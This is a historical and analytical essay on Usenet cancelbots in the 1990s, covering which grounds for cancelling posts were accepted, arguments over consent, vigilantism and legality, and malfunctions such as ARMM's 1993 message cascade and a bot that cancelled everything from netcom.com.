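Administrators refused to extend the binary rule to HTML, the formatting language of web pages. Web browsers had begun to post articles in HTML, which made them larger and hard to read in ordinary newsreaders, and many people on Usenet hated them. Someone suggested declaring HTML articles binaries so that the existing rule would cover them. Skirvin answered that they were not binaries under the current definition, and that the consensus behind binary cancels would probably disappear if anyone changed it. Each site could still filter HTML from its own server, and newer software did so automatically.

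For a while, copyright violations were an accepted ground for cancelling. Spencer had used them as his example of an important cancel, and Skirvin included them, with disclaimers, in an early version of his list. He removed them on 30 December 1997, explaining that cancels did little to stop a copyright violation from spreading because some sites ignored them, and that most administrators wanted to stay out of legal disputes. Some sites ignored spam cancels too, but that mattered less. Removing nine tenths of a spam spares readers most of it, but a secret document that survives on a tenth of the servers is still public.

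### The megaphone and the slippery slope

Cancellers said a rule about volume was not censorship. Skirvin compared spam to someone "blaring their message out in the middle of the night using a megaphone". A town that stops the noise isn't suppressing an opinion, since it would stop anyone else who was as loud.

Cancellers also had a legal motive for not judging content. The Judges List warned that a site which cancelled articles over their content could appear to take responsibility for everything it carried, including libel and pornography, and would then find it harder to defend itself as a mere carrier or bookseller. The Judges List's rule was much narrower than the spam cancellers'. It told people to cancel only their own articles and forgeries in their name, and to ask the author to withdraw anything else, even an advertisement or a chain letter.

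The megaphone comparison fits how cancellers chose their targets but not the penalty they imposed. A man who loses his megaphone can still speak, but a spammer who went over the limit lost every copy, including the first. Cancellers could also remove further copies for as long as the total over the past 45 days stayed too high. A penalty that limited only volume would have left one copy in place, or the first nineteen. Skirvin himself did not take the comparison very far. He conceded that many people would call any deletion of another person's words censorship, and that they might be right even where the deletion was justified.

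The main objection was that cancels would not stop at spam. Once administrators accept that outsiders may delete articles for one reason, it becomes easier to propose another. Hal Finney, a subscriber to the Cypherpunks list whose message Handler quoted in January 1995, recalled that somebody had anonymously posted a purported transcript of the last seconds of the crew of Challenger, the space shuttle that broke up in 1986. The outcry led to calls for cancelling anonymous posts in general. Depew's failure had discredited that idea, but the precedent still left Finney uneasy about Cancelmoose, who was then cancelling only spam.

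Dave Hayes, the administrator who ignored all cancels, thought this was the safest course. In a thread called *The Slippery Slope and Cancels*, Hayes (1996) published a change to the InterNetNews software that made a server reject every cancel and pass none on. It also rejected articles posted to replace earlier versions, which was the usual way to update a guide. A site that adopted the change was protected if people began cancelling posts for more and more reasons, but its users could no longer delete or replace their own posts.

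Skirvin replied that cancellers could keep the practice under control by sticking to reasons unrelated to content and treating every new reason with suspicion. He thought they had managed this so far, but admitted that was debatable.

### Whether the grounds multiplied

The notice of October 1995 and the last revision of Skirvin's guide, in September 1999, allow a rough check.

| Ground | October 1995 | September 1999 |
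|---|---|---|
| Separate copies | 20, down from 25 | 20 |
| Crossposted copies | 5 or more with an index above 30; consensus at 20 | index of 20 |
| Spew | broken gateways only | any long series of similar articles |
| Misplaced binaries | not listed | accepted, details in dispute |
| Copyright violations | not listed | accepted for a time, then dropped |
| HTML | not listed | refused |
| Advertisements as such | excluded | only in the `biz` hierarchy |

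The comparison somewhat exaggerates the growth, because the notice described one canceller's work against spam and spews, while Skirvin tried to cover every kind of cancel. For instance, the notice omits moderators' cancels and forgeries, but the Judges List had mentioned both eight months earlier. The list did grow, though, as spews came to include malicious posts as well as accidental ones, and binaries could be cancelled even if they were posted only once.

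Most of the new grounds for cancelling concerned size, format and place. Political opinions, insults and offensive pictures never became accepted grounds, though these were the cancels that people who warned of censorship feared most. Skirvin described cancels for any new reason as "more than hotly contested", and the cases of HTML and copyright support his description. Administrators could always stop accepting cancels, so a canceller needed the support of most of them to be effective.

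Some individual newsgroups and hierarchies did have rules about content. The `biz` hierarchy had its own label for cancels of advertisements. Some newsgroups, such as `alt.sex.cancel`, were traps, and crossposting an article to one gave cancellers permission to remove it. Depew invented a stricter method for newsgroups in the `alt` hierarchy, in which a bot cancelled every post without a keyword chosen by the group. Skirvin considered this radical and thought nobody should do it. He also worried more broadly that deleting posts after the fact in unmoderated newsgroups encouraged people who wanted to cancel whatever they disliked anywhere on Usenet.

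The most ambitious proposal came from Karl Denninger in November 1998. Garzik (1998) circulated the plan to other network operators as a warning in *Hold on to your news servers*. Denninger's system, Clean-News, would check every binary file for a digital signature made with the encryption program PGP. To get an approved signature, a poster would have to prove their identity to an authorised person, who would keep records that the police could obtain. The system would cancel any binary whose signature was missing, unknown or untrusted, even in newsgroups meant for binaries. Its cancels would carry a label so that sites could refuse them, and Denninger said he would send them only to sites that had agreed to exchange news with him.

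Garzik expected the cancels to leak onto the rest of Usenet, as supposedly private newsgroups always had, and to delete practically every binary on servers whose owners had never heard of Clean-News. Another critic asked how it served the public to make Denninger "the Lord High Executioner of Errant Binary Posts". Denninger replied that the public had an interest in getting copyright violations and child abuse images off Usenet. He defended his program entirely by the content it would remove, though it would have checked only whether a file's poster had registered, not what the file showed. Skirvin's list of accepted grounds for cancelling, revised ten months later, did not include unsigned binaries.

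## By what right volunteers deleted other people's posts

Denninger and every other third-party canceller had appointed themselves, even those who kept strictly to the volume rule. Legal scholars later called such people vigilantes. The word usually implies blame, but criminologists also use it as a neutral description.

### Whether the cancellers were vigilantes

According to MacDonald (2026), the most widely cited definition of vigilantism comes from the criminologist Les Johnston. His *What Is Vigilantism?* (1996) lists six features he considered necessary. The spam cancellers had most of them.

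| Feature | The spam cancellers |
|---|---|
| Planning and premeditation | Yes: they chose criteria in advance and wrote programs |
| Private citizens who take part voluntarily | Yes: some ran news servers, but that gave them no authority over other people's |
| "Autonomous citizenship", amounting to a social movement | Partly: they shared newsgroups and conventions, but often worked alone |
| Use or threat of force | Doubtful |
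| A response to the actual, potential or alleged breaking of established norms | Yes, if Usenet's custom against mass posting was an established norm |
| An aim of controlling crime or other infractions by offering security to participants and others | Roughly: they offered readable newsgroups |

On a strict reading, the cancellers were vigilantes only by analogy, because the definition in Johnston's *Vigilantism* centres on the use or threat of force, and they forced nobody. A canceller sent a request signed with someone else's name, and the server deleted the article because its owner had left it set to carry out such requests. That is closer to deception than to force, though it was still coercive in one sense, since the article's author had no way to resist.

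Calling a group of self-appointed enforcers vigilantes does not settle whether they acted rightly. Johnston's definition does not assume that vigilantes act outside the law, and MacDonald notes that both lynching and neighbourhood watches can share many features with the core cases of vigilantism. For *Law in Cyberspace*, a report in the lawyers' newspaper Legal Times, Wittes (1995) interviewed or quoted Cancelmoose and several supporters and critics. Cancelmoose and the supporters gave four justifications between them: sites consented to the cancels, the community had agreed on them, spam would have done more harm, and Cancelmoose used the power with restraint.

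### Consent by the sites

The argument from consent came from a reader of the net-abuse newsgroup who posted as Lazlo Nibble. Administrators could easily refuse Cancelmoose's cancels, Nibble wrote, so honouring them "strongly implies that they agree with the action being taken". Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. A cancel is a request, and no server has to carry it out.
2. A server's owner may delete anything stored on it.
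3. An administrator who could easily refuse cancels, but doesn't, agrees to them.
4. Each deletion is therefore the owner's decision, and the canceller only suggested it.

The third step is the weak one because news software commonly carried out cancels unless somebody changed the settings, so an administrator who had never considered the question looked the same as one who approved. An administrator might also have left cancels on so that users could withdraw their own posts. Skirvin wrote that until authenticated cancels caught on, there was no way to accept genuine cancels while avoiding forged ones. Labels such as `cyberspam` helped only with cancellers who chose to use them.

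The argument also justifies too much. By the time Wittes wrote, someone was cancelling posts in a newsgroup that discussed Scientology, and the servers that deleted spam for Cancelmoose deleted those posts too. If leaving cancels switched on counts as agreement, the administrators had agreed to both. Hostile cancellers later turned this reasoning into a slogan, "if one may cancel, all may cancel".

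Nobody asked users whether volunteers could delete posts. Readers had more reason to object than authors did, because an author has no claim to space on a stranger's server. Readers relied on their own provider for news, and it let outsiders remove articles without telling readers.

Dave Hayes's server shows how far an administrator could withhold consent. Vulis (1996), in *Cancel-proof archives*, reported that Hayes's "Site of Virtue" ignored both cancels and "rmgroups", messages asking servers to drop an entire newsgroup. Hayes and others who shared his views called themselves the Freedom Knights of Usenet. Timothy May, the fellow Cypherpunks list subscriber to whom Vulis was replying, also objected to the whole idea of cancelling. He thought that a message became part of the general feed once it had gone out, and said he would not honour cancels if he ran a site.

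So sites could refuse cancels in the 1990s. Hayes did and stayed on Usenet, though his users could not withdraw their own posts and deletions upstream still affected them. Skirvin told administrators that they were welcome to turn cancels off but that it probably wasn't the best option, and he attributed the idea to a few vocal people. By 2009, Allbery and Lindsey reported that many sites ignored all cancels. Nibble's reasoning would then have supported the opposite conclusion, because those sites had clearly stopped agreeing.

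The consent argument faced a harder test in 1998, when the people refusing cancels were responsible for newsgroups instead of servers. On 18 July someone recreated the `free` hierarchy on the principle of "no control, no cancels, no rmgroups". Even authors were not supposed to cancel their own posts there. Skirvin reports that the spam cancellers were outraged, because they did not necessarily want to exempt `free` from their programs and resented being told to do so without any discussion. Their opponents answered that cancellers had to follow the wishes of the people responsible for a hierarchy, and asked how those who refused were any better than rogue cancellers.

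The cancellers' own conventions supported the opponents. Under Skirvin's guide, a hierarchy's maintainers were among the people with official standing to cancel posts in it, and cancellers accepted that the Dutch `nl` hierarchy could use its own spam index. It would be odd if maintainers could ask for stricter treatment but not for an exemption. An exemption was presumably also easy to program, at least for articles posted only to `free`.

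Cancelling spam in `free` was defensible for two reasons. First, every server that carried `free` had to store its spam, so the hierarchy's creators were imposing their decision on administrators who might never have heard of the principle. Second, crossposting made a clean exemption impossible, because a cancel for an article posted to both a `free` newsgroup and a `comp` newsgroup removed it from both. Exempting every article that appeared in `free` would have let spammers protect an advertisement everywhere by adding one `free` newsgroup to its header.

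The argument died down without being resolved. In 1999 Skirvin was still asking whether cancellers had to seek permission or hierarchies had to request an exemption and help make it work. Some administrators had proposed an opt-in rule in 1998, which would have put the burden on the cancellers, but the bots were already running, so in practice the burden stayed on everyone else.

### Agreement in the newsgroups

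Supporters of Cancelmoose also appealed to custom. They reasoned that Usenet had no legislature, so its rules could only come from its users. In their view, those users had discussed spam in public for months and nearly all of them wanted it gone, so a volunteer who deleted it was acting for the community.

Lawyers in the mid-1990s found this kind of self-government attractive because it resembled the medieval "law merchant", the customary rules that traders from different parts of Europe enforced among themselves. David Post, a law professor at Georgetown University, compared system operators to the administrators of a medieval trade fair. People who followed the operators' rules could take part, and participants would act together against anyone who did not. Henry Perritt, of Villanova University, was less flattering and compared the Net's self-government to "a combination of tribal and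 feudal governance".

The evidence of agreement was thin. Wittes found no polls, though most of the messages he saw in newsgroups supported Cancelmoose. Karen Lofstrom, a Usenet regular who answered his enquiry, put support at 99 percent of those who expressed an opinion and said the few who objected were "not well-regarded members of the Net community". Her figure was an impression, and it left out everyone who had never joined the discussion. By describing the objectors this way, she also came close to defining the community as the people who agreed.

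Mark Lemley, a law professor at the University of Texas, developed this objection in *The Law and Economics of Internet Norms* (1999), which argued mainly that courts should not defer to the internet's own customs. He wrote that such customs work in small, stable groups, like cattle ranchers or diamond dealers, whose members have similar interests and can punish each other. But the internet had grown from under a million scientists to more than fifty million people of every kind. He saw no evidence that most of them had ever thought about the proper penalty for an off-topic post, let alone about cancelbots. System administrators did, but he considered them "hardly a large or representative sample".

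Lemley also objected that a group must find a way to tell newcomers its rules before it can fairly enforce them. People learned Usenet's rule from the administrators' newsgroups or the introductory guides, and an advertiser who had just bought an internet account might have read neither. Canter and Siegel could not plead ignorance after the first wave of complaints, but a first-time offender often could, and the cancellers deleted those posts too.

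Lemley concluded that cancelling was "vigilantism and not consensus adoption of norms", because a small group with the technical means decided what the norms were. He overstated his case when he added that there was no agreed set of rules, since Skirvin and Lewis were publishing numerical thresholds at the time and most cancellers applied them. He called the draft of his essay a polemic, and he conceded that individual decisions to cancel might well be justified.

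Agreement among administrators carried more weight than Lemley allowed, because they were paying for the disks and the telephone lines. They needed no wider vote to decide what their own servers should store. Their agreement gave much weaker support to the claim that the cancellers spoke for Usenet. Even the cancellers' opponents took part in the discussion, and both Hayes and Vulis appear in the list of people who helped Skirvin with his guide. But a loose discussion produced no decision that a dissenter could appeal or a later majority could clearly reverse.

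Usenet had a more formal procedure for creating newsgroups, which Grimmelmann (2010) describes in *The Internet is a Semicommons*. A central board handled the proposals. Someone announced a proposal publicly, people discussed it and voted, and most server operators accepted the certified result. The cancellers had no comparable procedure for settling who could cancel posts and when, and relied on discussion and straw polls.

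### The Judges List

One group did try to create something like a court. In February 1995 David Stodolsky, a researcher in Copenhagen, posted its guide to eleven newsgroups and signed as "Judges-L Registrar". The guide, which a Cypherpunks reader forwarded in *Judge not…*, set out a procedure for objectionable posts:

1. The person objecting writes to the poster, explains the objection and asks for a cancellation. The letter also says how to join the discussion on the Judges List.
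2. If that fails, the person sends the list a complete copy of the post, the letter and any reply that the poster or an administrator is willing to have forwarded.
3. Members discuss the complaint, and both parties can take part.
4. The list gives an opinion.

People who thought someone had wrongly cancelled their posts could use the same procedure. The list was also meant to build a database of repeat offenders.

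The programme was modest in some ways, since the guide discouraged third-party cancels and described the list's rulings on doubtful cases as opinions. But the guide also promised to resolve disputes and attached a trademark sign to the name "NetNews Judges". The reader who forwarded the guide did not consider the list a major threat, but thought this sort of thing needed "to be nipped in the bud".

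In Skirvin's version, Stodolsky decided that he was going to be in charge of cancels, and the rest of the world didn't want an "Emperor of Usenet". The list dissolved after a short exchange of insults. Skirvin conceded that its guide was technically accurate, though he said it had little influence on his own guide. His description is unkind and the list's guide is milder, but both describe Stodolsky as offering to settle other people's disputes when hardly anyone had asked him to.

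Administrators supported Cancelmoose, who was anonymous and took complaints only after deleting posts, yet they turned away a named person who offered both sides a hearing before any deletion. The reason was probably how much authority each claimed. Cancelmoose did one narrow job that administrators already wanted done, and they could judge the results. The Judges List proposed a standing body that could take up any complaint about any post, and asking for that authority seems to have made administrators less willing to grant it.

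One of the four contributors named in the list's guide was Dimitri Vulis. Within two years Phrack was publishing his cancelbot.

### Necessity

Wittes asked Cancelmoose whether cancels that most people accepted would lead to cancels they didn't. Cancelmoose agreed that the objection was valid but said that people on Usenet had already weighed it and concluded that spam and the attacks it provoked on spammers were a greater threat than "people writing cancelbots".

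The mention of attacks makes this a better argument than a complaint about clutter. After the Green Card advertisement, angry users had crashed Internet Direct's mail computer, which hurt all the company's other customers. If cancels calmed people down, they might have prevented rougher retaliation. The argument is then that unchecked spam would have made Usenet unusable, or provoked reprisals that did the same, and that no milder remedy was enough. On this view, volunteers were justified in sending cancels because cancels did less damage than they prevented.

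The first premise was weaker in 1994 than in 1996. In December 1994 Cancelmoose was deleting an advertisement that had gone to 150 newsgroups, which probably would not have overwhelmed Usenet. By October 1996 Cancelmoose's site was counting about 275,000 spam messages a month. But the volunteers had established their position two years earlier, when the emergency was much harder to demonstrate.

Volunteers had milder remedies than cancelling posts. Wittes found that readers of the net-abuse newsgroup often wrote to the administrator of the site a spam came from, who frequently dealt with the spammer and apologised. Skirvin told would-be cancellers to try every alternative first, including a polite message to the poster, a complaint to the poster's administrator, moderation and killfiles. This was good advice for dealing with a few careless advertisers, but it was much less useful against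 people who expected to lose their accounts and had others ready.

Grimmelmann largely supports the premise that nothing milder was enough. Moderation took hours of volunteer work and slowed conversation. A killfile could hide posts from a familiar nuisance, but most spammers were strangers, and the server still had to carry their posts. An administrator who deleted spam from one server had to watch all of Usenet to find it, and the same messages remained on other servers. The members of a newsgroup knew best what belonged there, but they controlled none of the servers.

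Grimmelmann disagrees with the cancellers about whether their remedy worked. In his view, cancelbots escalated the spam wars instead of ending them. Spammers tried to post faster than volunteers could cancel, and hostile users cancelled innocent people's posts, until many administrators stopped honouring cancels. Grimmelmann had the benefit of hindsight, which the cancellers of 1995 lacked. They did remove a great deal of spam during the years when most servers honoured their cancels, but they could not show how Usenet would have fared without them, because the bots never all stopped at once.

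Even if someone had to act, that did not entitle any particular volunteer to do so. Necessity is also easy to claim. According to Goldman, a Singapore newspaper article in the summer of 1995 held up Cancelmoose as a model for keeping Singaporeans away from "smut". The article treated smut as an emergency and suggested that any citizen with the technical skill could clear it away, and that doing so would be in the public interest.

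### Restraint and answerability

Some supporters cared less about where the cancellers' authority came from than about how they used it. Readers have little to fear from a person who deletes only what a neutral rule covers, announces every deletion, listens to complaints and corrects mistakes. Such a person might deserve to be tolerated even without a mandate.

Every notice from Cancelmoose included a copy of the deleted message, a list of the newsgroups it had gone to, a justification, and the information administrators needed to override the cancels. In the standard text, Cancelmoose promised that other posts by the same person would "remain untouched by me", so the penalty applied only to the message and its author could keep posting.

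This was enough for most people who followed the administrators' newsgroups, and the anonymity bothered them surprisingly little. They could check each deletion against the copy in the notice without knowing who had deleted the post. But Patrick Clawson, who ran a software company in California, called Cancelmoose "a one-man crime wave" and asked how anyone was supposed to deal with civil-rights violations that crossed national borders.

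Clawson's complaint points to a gap in the argument. Cancelmoose answered questions, but nobody could dismiss Cancelmoose or sue someone whose name they didn't know. Chris Lewis ran more of a risk because he used his real name and had an employer. Otherwise, the safeguards depended on the canceller's character, which could vary from one canceller to the next.

The next bot was Cosmo Roadkill, run by someone who went by "Uncle Roadkill". It held the record for the most cancels and, in Skirvin's view, removed most of Usenet's spam by itself. People were pleased at first, but then they found more and more mistakes. Skirvin could have accepted the mistakes, since no bot was perfect, but Uncle Roadkill never responded to complaints. Under the conventions Skirvin had written down, anyone who would not listen to complaints should not run a cancelbot.

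Loss of support was supposed to keep bot operators in check. Skirvin warned them that if people did not accept a bot's purpose, it would achieve nothing except abuse and the loss of the operator's account. But people accepted the purpose of Cosmo's cancels and objected to the conduct, which they could not punish without giving up the spam removal. A site that refused the cancels would have had to put up with more spam or find another way to block it. The more a canceller removed, the harder it was to do without that canceller. In 1999 Skirvin had no solution to report, only that "at least people are outraged".

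Cosmo Roadkill's case weakens the argument from restraint more than any hostile attack does, because administrators had never accepted the hostile cancellers. Cosmo was removing the right kind of message for an accepted reason, but no one could control the cancellations.

### What the law said

Contracts gave providers the clearest legal authority. Almost every privately owned system required users to accept its rules before logging on, so a provider could generally discipline its own customers. The Judges List thought a site should be allowed to cancel its own users' unlawful posts and that a user agreement should let it discipline them. But legal authority did not guarantee fair treatment. Wittes reported that America Online had recently closed an undisclosed number of accounts after complaints about child pornography, without notifying their owners. Users who felt wronged could write to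 the company's terms-of-service office. Cancelmoose had no contract with users but gave a fuller public account of each deletion than America Online gave of these closures.

Outsiders had less to rely on. Skirvin guessed that third-party cancels were lawful in the United States but that cancels based on content were illegal. He presented this as the best information available, and said that no court had tested it and that it would not apply in other countries even if one had. He did not explain where the distinction came from.

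It resembles a rule of American constitutional law. Courts are much more suspicious of a restriction on speech if it depends on what the speaker says than if it limits only the time, place or volume. But Goldman, who practised internet law, pointed out that the First Amendment does not bind private individuals. He imagined that Tom dislikes Harry and runs a bot that cancels everything Harry posts. Goldman was not sure that Tom would be breaking any law. A court might stretch a harassment statute to cover the case, but few of those statutes accounted for what people could do online. If Tom used an anonymous remailer or lived abroad, Harry might have no useful remedy anyway.

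If Goldman was right, the volume rule gave the cancellers less legal protection than they believed, and their enemies had less to fear. A content-based cancel might still have been illegal for another reason, such as the forged name, but a spam cancel with the same forgery would have been open to the same charge.

The other legal reason for avoiding content was liability. According to the Judges List, people who cancelled posts over their content could make their own sites liable for everything those sites carried. In February 1996 the US Congress removed much of that danger for American sites with section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online services from most liability for their users' posts and protects them when they remove objectionable material in good faith.

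Legal scholars drew different conclusions from this. Paul Ohm's 1999 case study of Usenet, *On Regulating the Internet*, argued that it was still "too early for a legislature to intervene". Grimmelmann, who quotes the phrase, counts Ohm among a few scholars who had put their hopes in technical self-defence. Lemley, also writing in 1999, worried more about the people doing the defending. He could not see what would restrain a canceller whom the community disliked, and he trusted judges more to apply the law than to discover what "the Net community" wanted.

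Perritt told Wittes in 1995 that the final test of self-government was whether an outside court would decline to interfere in a dispute. When Skirvin last revised his guide, in September 1999, he knew of no court ruling on cancels, so it was still unsettled whether the cancellers met that test.

A decade later, Grimmelmann thought that Usenet had lacked an adequate institution. A larger body might have developed a coherent policy on cancels and applied it across all the servers and newsgroups, but Usenet's existing bodies were too weak, and people distrusted them too much. Redesigning the software would have required broad agreement among users and server owners, who would have had to give up some of the independence they valued in Usenet.

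## Malfunctions, wrong deletions and costs to bystanders

Cancelbots also did unintended damage. A bot could react to its own output and flood a newsgroup. It could apply a rule to far too many people, or mistake an innocent post for a copy of known spam. Cancels meant for a few consenting sites could also spread to servers whose owners had not asked for them, adding traffic.

### ARMM, March 1993

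Richard Depew called his script against anonymous posts ARMM, for "Automated Retroactive Minimal Moderation". Before he ran it, he emailed everyone who had recently posted anonymously in the `sci` newsgroups. His letter, which circulated on the Cypherpunks list as *Re: warning to "sci" anonymous posters*, told them that he had not read their posts and had nothing against them personally. He objected that Julf, the operator of anon.penet.fi, let people post anonymously in newsgroups without finding out whether the readers wanted it. Depew warned that if Julf did not soon block such posts, ARMM would cancel every post from his server to `sci` for one weekend.

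Depew said he would turn the script off if Julf accepted a proposal for different default settings in different hierarchies. He would also respect the decision of any newsgroup that wanted anonymous posts, and a clear majority in a straw vote would be enough. Anyone who could not wait until Monday could use another anonymous server, ask a friend to post, or sign their own name. Depew apologised in advance and described the weekend as a demonstration that such a block could work. This was more considerate than much of what came later, since even Cancelmoose announced deletions only afterwards.

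ARMM ran at least twice. May (1993), in *Many Important Items in the News*, told the Cypherpunks list that ARMM had sent cancels for anonymous messages in certain newsgroups over the weekend, and that a major row had followed. Thomas (1993), in *Distributed anonymous posting*, joined the resulting discussion on Thursday 25 March, so the weekend was probably 20 and 21 March. May reported no malfunction, but Julf replied that ARMM had "backfired in a spectacular fashion", because it led many people to speak up for his service. He did not mention a malfunction either, which suggests that ARMM had turned people against it before it broke down.

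ARMM malfunctioned on the night of 30 March. According to the Jargon File's entry *ARMM*, the part of the program that recognised anonymous posts also matched its own control messages. ARMM therefore issued a message about its own message, then another about that one, and continued until it had posted more than 200 messages to `news.admin.policy`, the newsgroup where people had been debating Depew's plan.

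Each message took the ID, the subject and some other headers of the one before and added text to them. If a header line grew by 40 characters each time, for example, the 200th message would have had a line of 8,000 characters, enough to fill about four screens of an old 80-by-24 terminal, and the 200 versions of that line would have totaled about 800,000 characters. Usenet's own protection against loops didn't help because it depended on spotting a repeated Message-ID, and every message in the cascade had a new and longer one.

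The flood crashed at least one mail system and annoyed people who paid line charges for their news. Others found it funny. One poster called it "instant Usenet history", and hackers adopted the word "despew" for this kind of accident.

The surviving accounts disagree about much of this.

| Account | What went wrong | Duration or size | What ARMM cancelled, or was meant to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depew's letter, before the first run | | under 48 hours planned | posts to `sci` from anon.penet.fi |
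| May, on the first run | nothing reported | part of a weekend | anonymous posts in certain newsgroups |
| *ARMM* | the program matched its own control messages | over 200 messages in a night | posts from anonymous-posting sites |
| Skirvin | a simple spelling error by Depew | several hours | not stated |
| Goldman | "erratic behavior" | 12 hours | one anonymous post in `sci` |
| Handler, from memory in 1995 | not stated | not stated | posts from anon.penet.fi in all seven main hierarchies |

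Some of the differences may not be real contradictions. A misspelt name in a test meant to exempt ARMM's own messages would have caused the loop that the Jargon File describes, although neither source connects the two. The twelve hours could be ARMM's whole run, with the flood lasting several of them. Another edition of *ARMM* dates the cascade to 31 March, which is a small discrepancy for an overnight event.

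Goldman's account of a single cancelled post is harder to reconcile with May's report of cancels in several newsgroups, unless Goldman was describing only the second run. May also mentioned that Julf had shut his server down. If it was still closed on 30 March, ARMM would have found few of the posts Depew had written it to remove. Depew's letter is the best evidence of the scope he first planned, since he wrote it at the time and Handler was recalling events almost two years later. The plan could have grown after he wrote the letter.

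ARMM also gave senders a reason to drop the labels that readers could use to hide anonymous posts from themselves, because it used those labels to delete posts for everyone. May suggested that the Cypherpunks' own remailers, which forwarded messages without their senders' names, stop labelling them "Nobody" or "Anonymous" and use a changing list of fictional or historical names, so that programs like ARMM could not find them. Phil Karn, another subscriber, objected that being able to filter anonymous messages answered many of the usual complaints about them. Thomas quotes May conceding that this was a very good point.

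### Everything from netcom.com

ARMM caused most of its trouble by adding messages. Another cancelbot was misconfigured and started cancelling every article from netcom.com, the domain of the provider that had closed Laurence Canter's account in 1994. Skirvin ranked this as the worst cancelbot accident, well above ARMM. He did not give the date, name the operator, say how many articles were lost or explain the misconfiguration.

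A small slip can produce such a result. An operator might want to cancel posts from `seller@netcom.com` but use a program that ignores everything before the @ sign. Even if the operator was right about the seller and the rule, the bot would delete posts from all of the provider's customers, including those with no other connection to the seller.

Skirvin's ranking also makes sense because some errors were harder to notice than others. The administrators who read `news.admin.policy` could hardly miss 200 messages with headers several screens long. But a reader in a cooking newsgroup would not notice that one provider's posts had stopped arriving, and a Netcom customer who got no replies might have assumed that nobody was interested. The bot also accidentally imposed the administrators' heaviest sanction, cancelling everything from a provider, which they used deliberately only after public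 discussion and a warning.

### Innocent posts that matched a spam pattern

Even correctly configured bots deleted some posts that were not spam. Skirvin's list of reasons why a blameless article might vanish included the possibility that it had "triggered the searching criteria for a continuing spam".

The volume rule did not protect an innocent post that matched the pattern. The post counted as another copy of a message already over the limit, even if its author had posted it only once, in one newsgroup. Someone who quoted an advertisement's telephone number to warn other readers could have had the warning deleted.

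Operators could have made their patterns narrower, but then even more spam would have got through. Skirvin noted that the scanning software sometimes missed messages.

An author whose post had disappeared could write to the canceller, who would usually get it reposted and help the author avoid a second deletion. But the new copy arrived late, perhaps after the conversation had moved on, and because it needed a new Message-ID, sites that had ignored the cancel now had the article twice.

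People whose posts were wrongly cancelled also had to find out what had happened. When people asked why their post was cancelled, Skirvin's answer was "It probably wasn't". That was right for nearly everyone who asked, since most missing articles had expired, but the few whose posts had been cancelled had to find the cancel message before it expired too.

How many victims there were is unknown, since Skirvin gives no error rate for any bot. A calculation with invented figures shows why a low rate would not have been much comfort. Suppose that people post 500,000 legitimate articles a day and that a bot wrongly matches 0.1% of them:

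500,000 × 0.001 = 500 wrong deletions a day

A person who posts once a day would lose an article about every three years, and would probably blame the software. The same error rate is much worse for the operator. If the bot also removes 8,300 real spam messages a day, about Chris Lewis's average at his busiest, then 500 of its 8,800 cancels are mistakes, or nearly 6%. If one author in ten notices and complains, the operator has fifty complaints a day to answer and fifty articles to restore, while the other 450 stay deleted.

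The share of cancels that are mistaken also depends on how much spam there is. If spam fell to 500 messages a day and nothing else changed, half of the bot's cancels would remove legitimate posts. A bot that people tolerated when spam was heavy could therefore do more harm than good when spam was light, even though the bot itself hadn't changed.

### Cancels that would not stay where they belonged

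Karl Denninger promised to send his Clean-News cancels, which targeted unregistered binary files, only to sites that wanted them. The network operators who discussed the plan in November 1998 mostly doubted that anyone could confine the cancels to those sites.

Denninger's first statement, of 12 November, which Garzik attached in full to his warning, described an opt-out service. Administrators who did not want the cancels were to exclude the pseudosite `clean-news`. Those who did want them were to "do nothing", apart from making sure that their neighbours were not blocking the cancels. An administrator who had never heard of Clean-News would therefore have been in the same position as one who had chosen it. A site could also ask to receive the cancels directly. Denninger recommended that it tell its neighbours if it passed them on, but he admitted that he could not enforce this.

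By the next evening Denninger had published a list of questions and answers that called the system opt-in and promised not to release the cancels into Usenet generally. Someone quoted it against Garzik, who answered with an argument in several steps, in a second message to the same list:

1. Suppose that the system is opt-in and that its cancels go only to subscribers.
2. At some point, something goes wrong and cancels reach the rest of Usenet.
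3. Every administrator must then change their settings to refuse the cancels, or everyone who posts binaries must register with Denninger.
4. The system is now opt-out, and it deletes legitimate posts by people who have nothing to do with Denninger or his subscribers.

Garzik wrote that the promise could be true only if the system never failed. He thought failure was likely because every earlier attempt to keep articles inside part of Usenet had failed. His main example was ClariNet, a commercial news service that was still struggling with leaks despite having far more money and lawyers than Denninger. Usenet II, a network within Usenet that used special software to keep its articles in, also leaked, though less often.

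This argument is persuasive because Usenet floods messages from server to server, so one misconfigured site is enough to let a cancel out. Suppose 100 sites subscribe, and each has a 1% chance of misconfiguring its connections in a given year. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one site leaks is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Care at Denninger's end would not change that figure. Steve Sobol, who worked on spam for an internet provider, had no doubt that Denninger could configure a server, but pointed out that he was "only human". Dean Anderson thought the scheme would be safe if no server ever carried both ordinary Usenet and Denninger's cancels, but he thought it unreasonable to expect that.

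A leak would have mattered less if servers had ignored cancels by default. In *An alternative suggestion*, Marshall (1998) told Denninger that Denninger might regard his own cancels as advice, but many administrators installed InterNetNews with cancels switched on and never changed the setting. He proposed that Denninger send NoCeM notices instead, which would affect only sites that had chosen to follow them.

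Denninger replied to his critics on 15 November that the server would send only cancels, and only to sites that connected to it for that purpose. When another subscriber called it unacceptable to act unilaterally, Denninger answered that he could not do so even if he wanted to, because the cancels would spread only with the help of people who agreed with him. Without such people, he wrote, there would be no point in setting up the service. He added that the critics had no right to tell others that they could not receive it.

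He was right about that, but Garzik's objection concerned sites that had not subscribed, and their neighbours could not consent for them. Denninger had also made it harder to hold anyone responsible. He wrote with a smile that nobody could work out where the system got its articles or cut off the supply, because it would take in articles and send out only cancels. Anderson replied that the leaks would show who was connected to it, and listed the companies he would complain to.

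Nobody in the exchange could cite an actual leak from Clean-News. Denninger said the software worked, but on 15 November a non-profit organisation still had to buy the hardware for it. Garzik based the prediction on what had happened to other closed parts of Usenet.

### Traffic and timing

Garzik also argued that cancels made Usenet's traffic problem worse. Every cancel is an additional article, and he thought faster cancelling had led spammers to post more, and faster. He expected that if Denninger's cancels escaped, the sudden volume would overwhelm many slower sites.

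Denninger objected that his system would catch half of the bad articles before they reached other sites. Garzik answered that most articles reached well-connected sites within 30 to 60 seconds of posting, and almost all reached their destinations within 10 to 15 minutes. A canceller has to receive and examine an article before sending the cancel, which then has to overtake the article. Garzik called a cancel that arrived first "the exception, not the rule". Administrators could improve the odds only by deliberately delaying all articles. Garzik said that others had posted the measurements in two technical newsgroups, and that Denninger did not respond to them.

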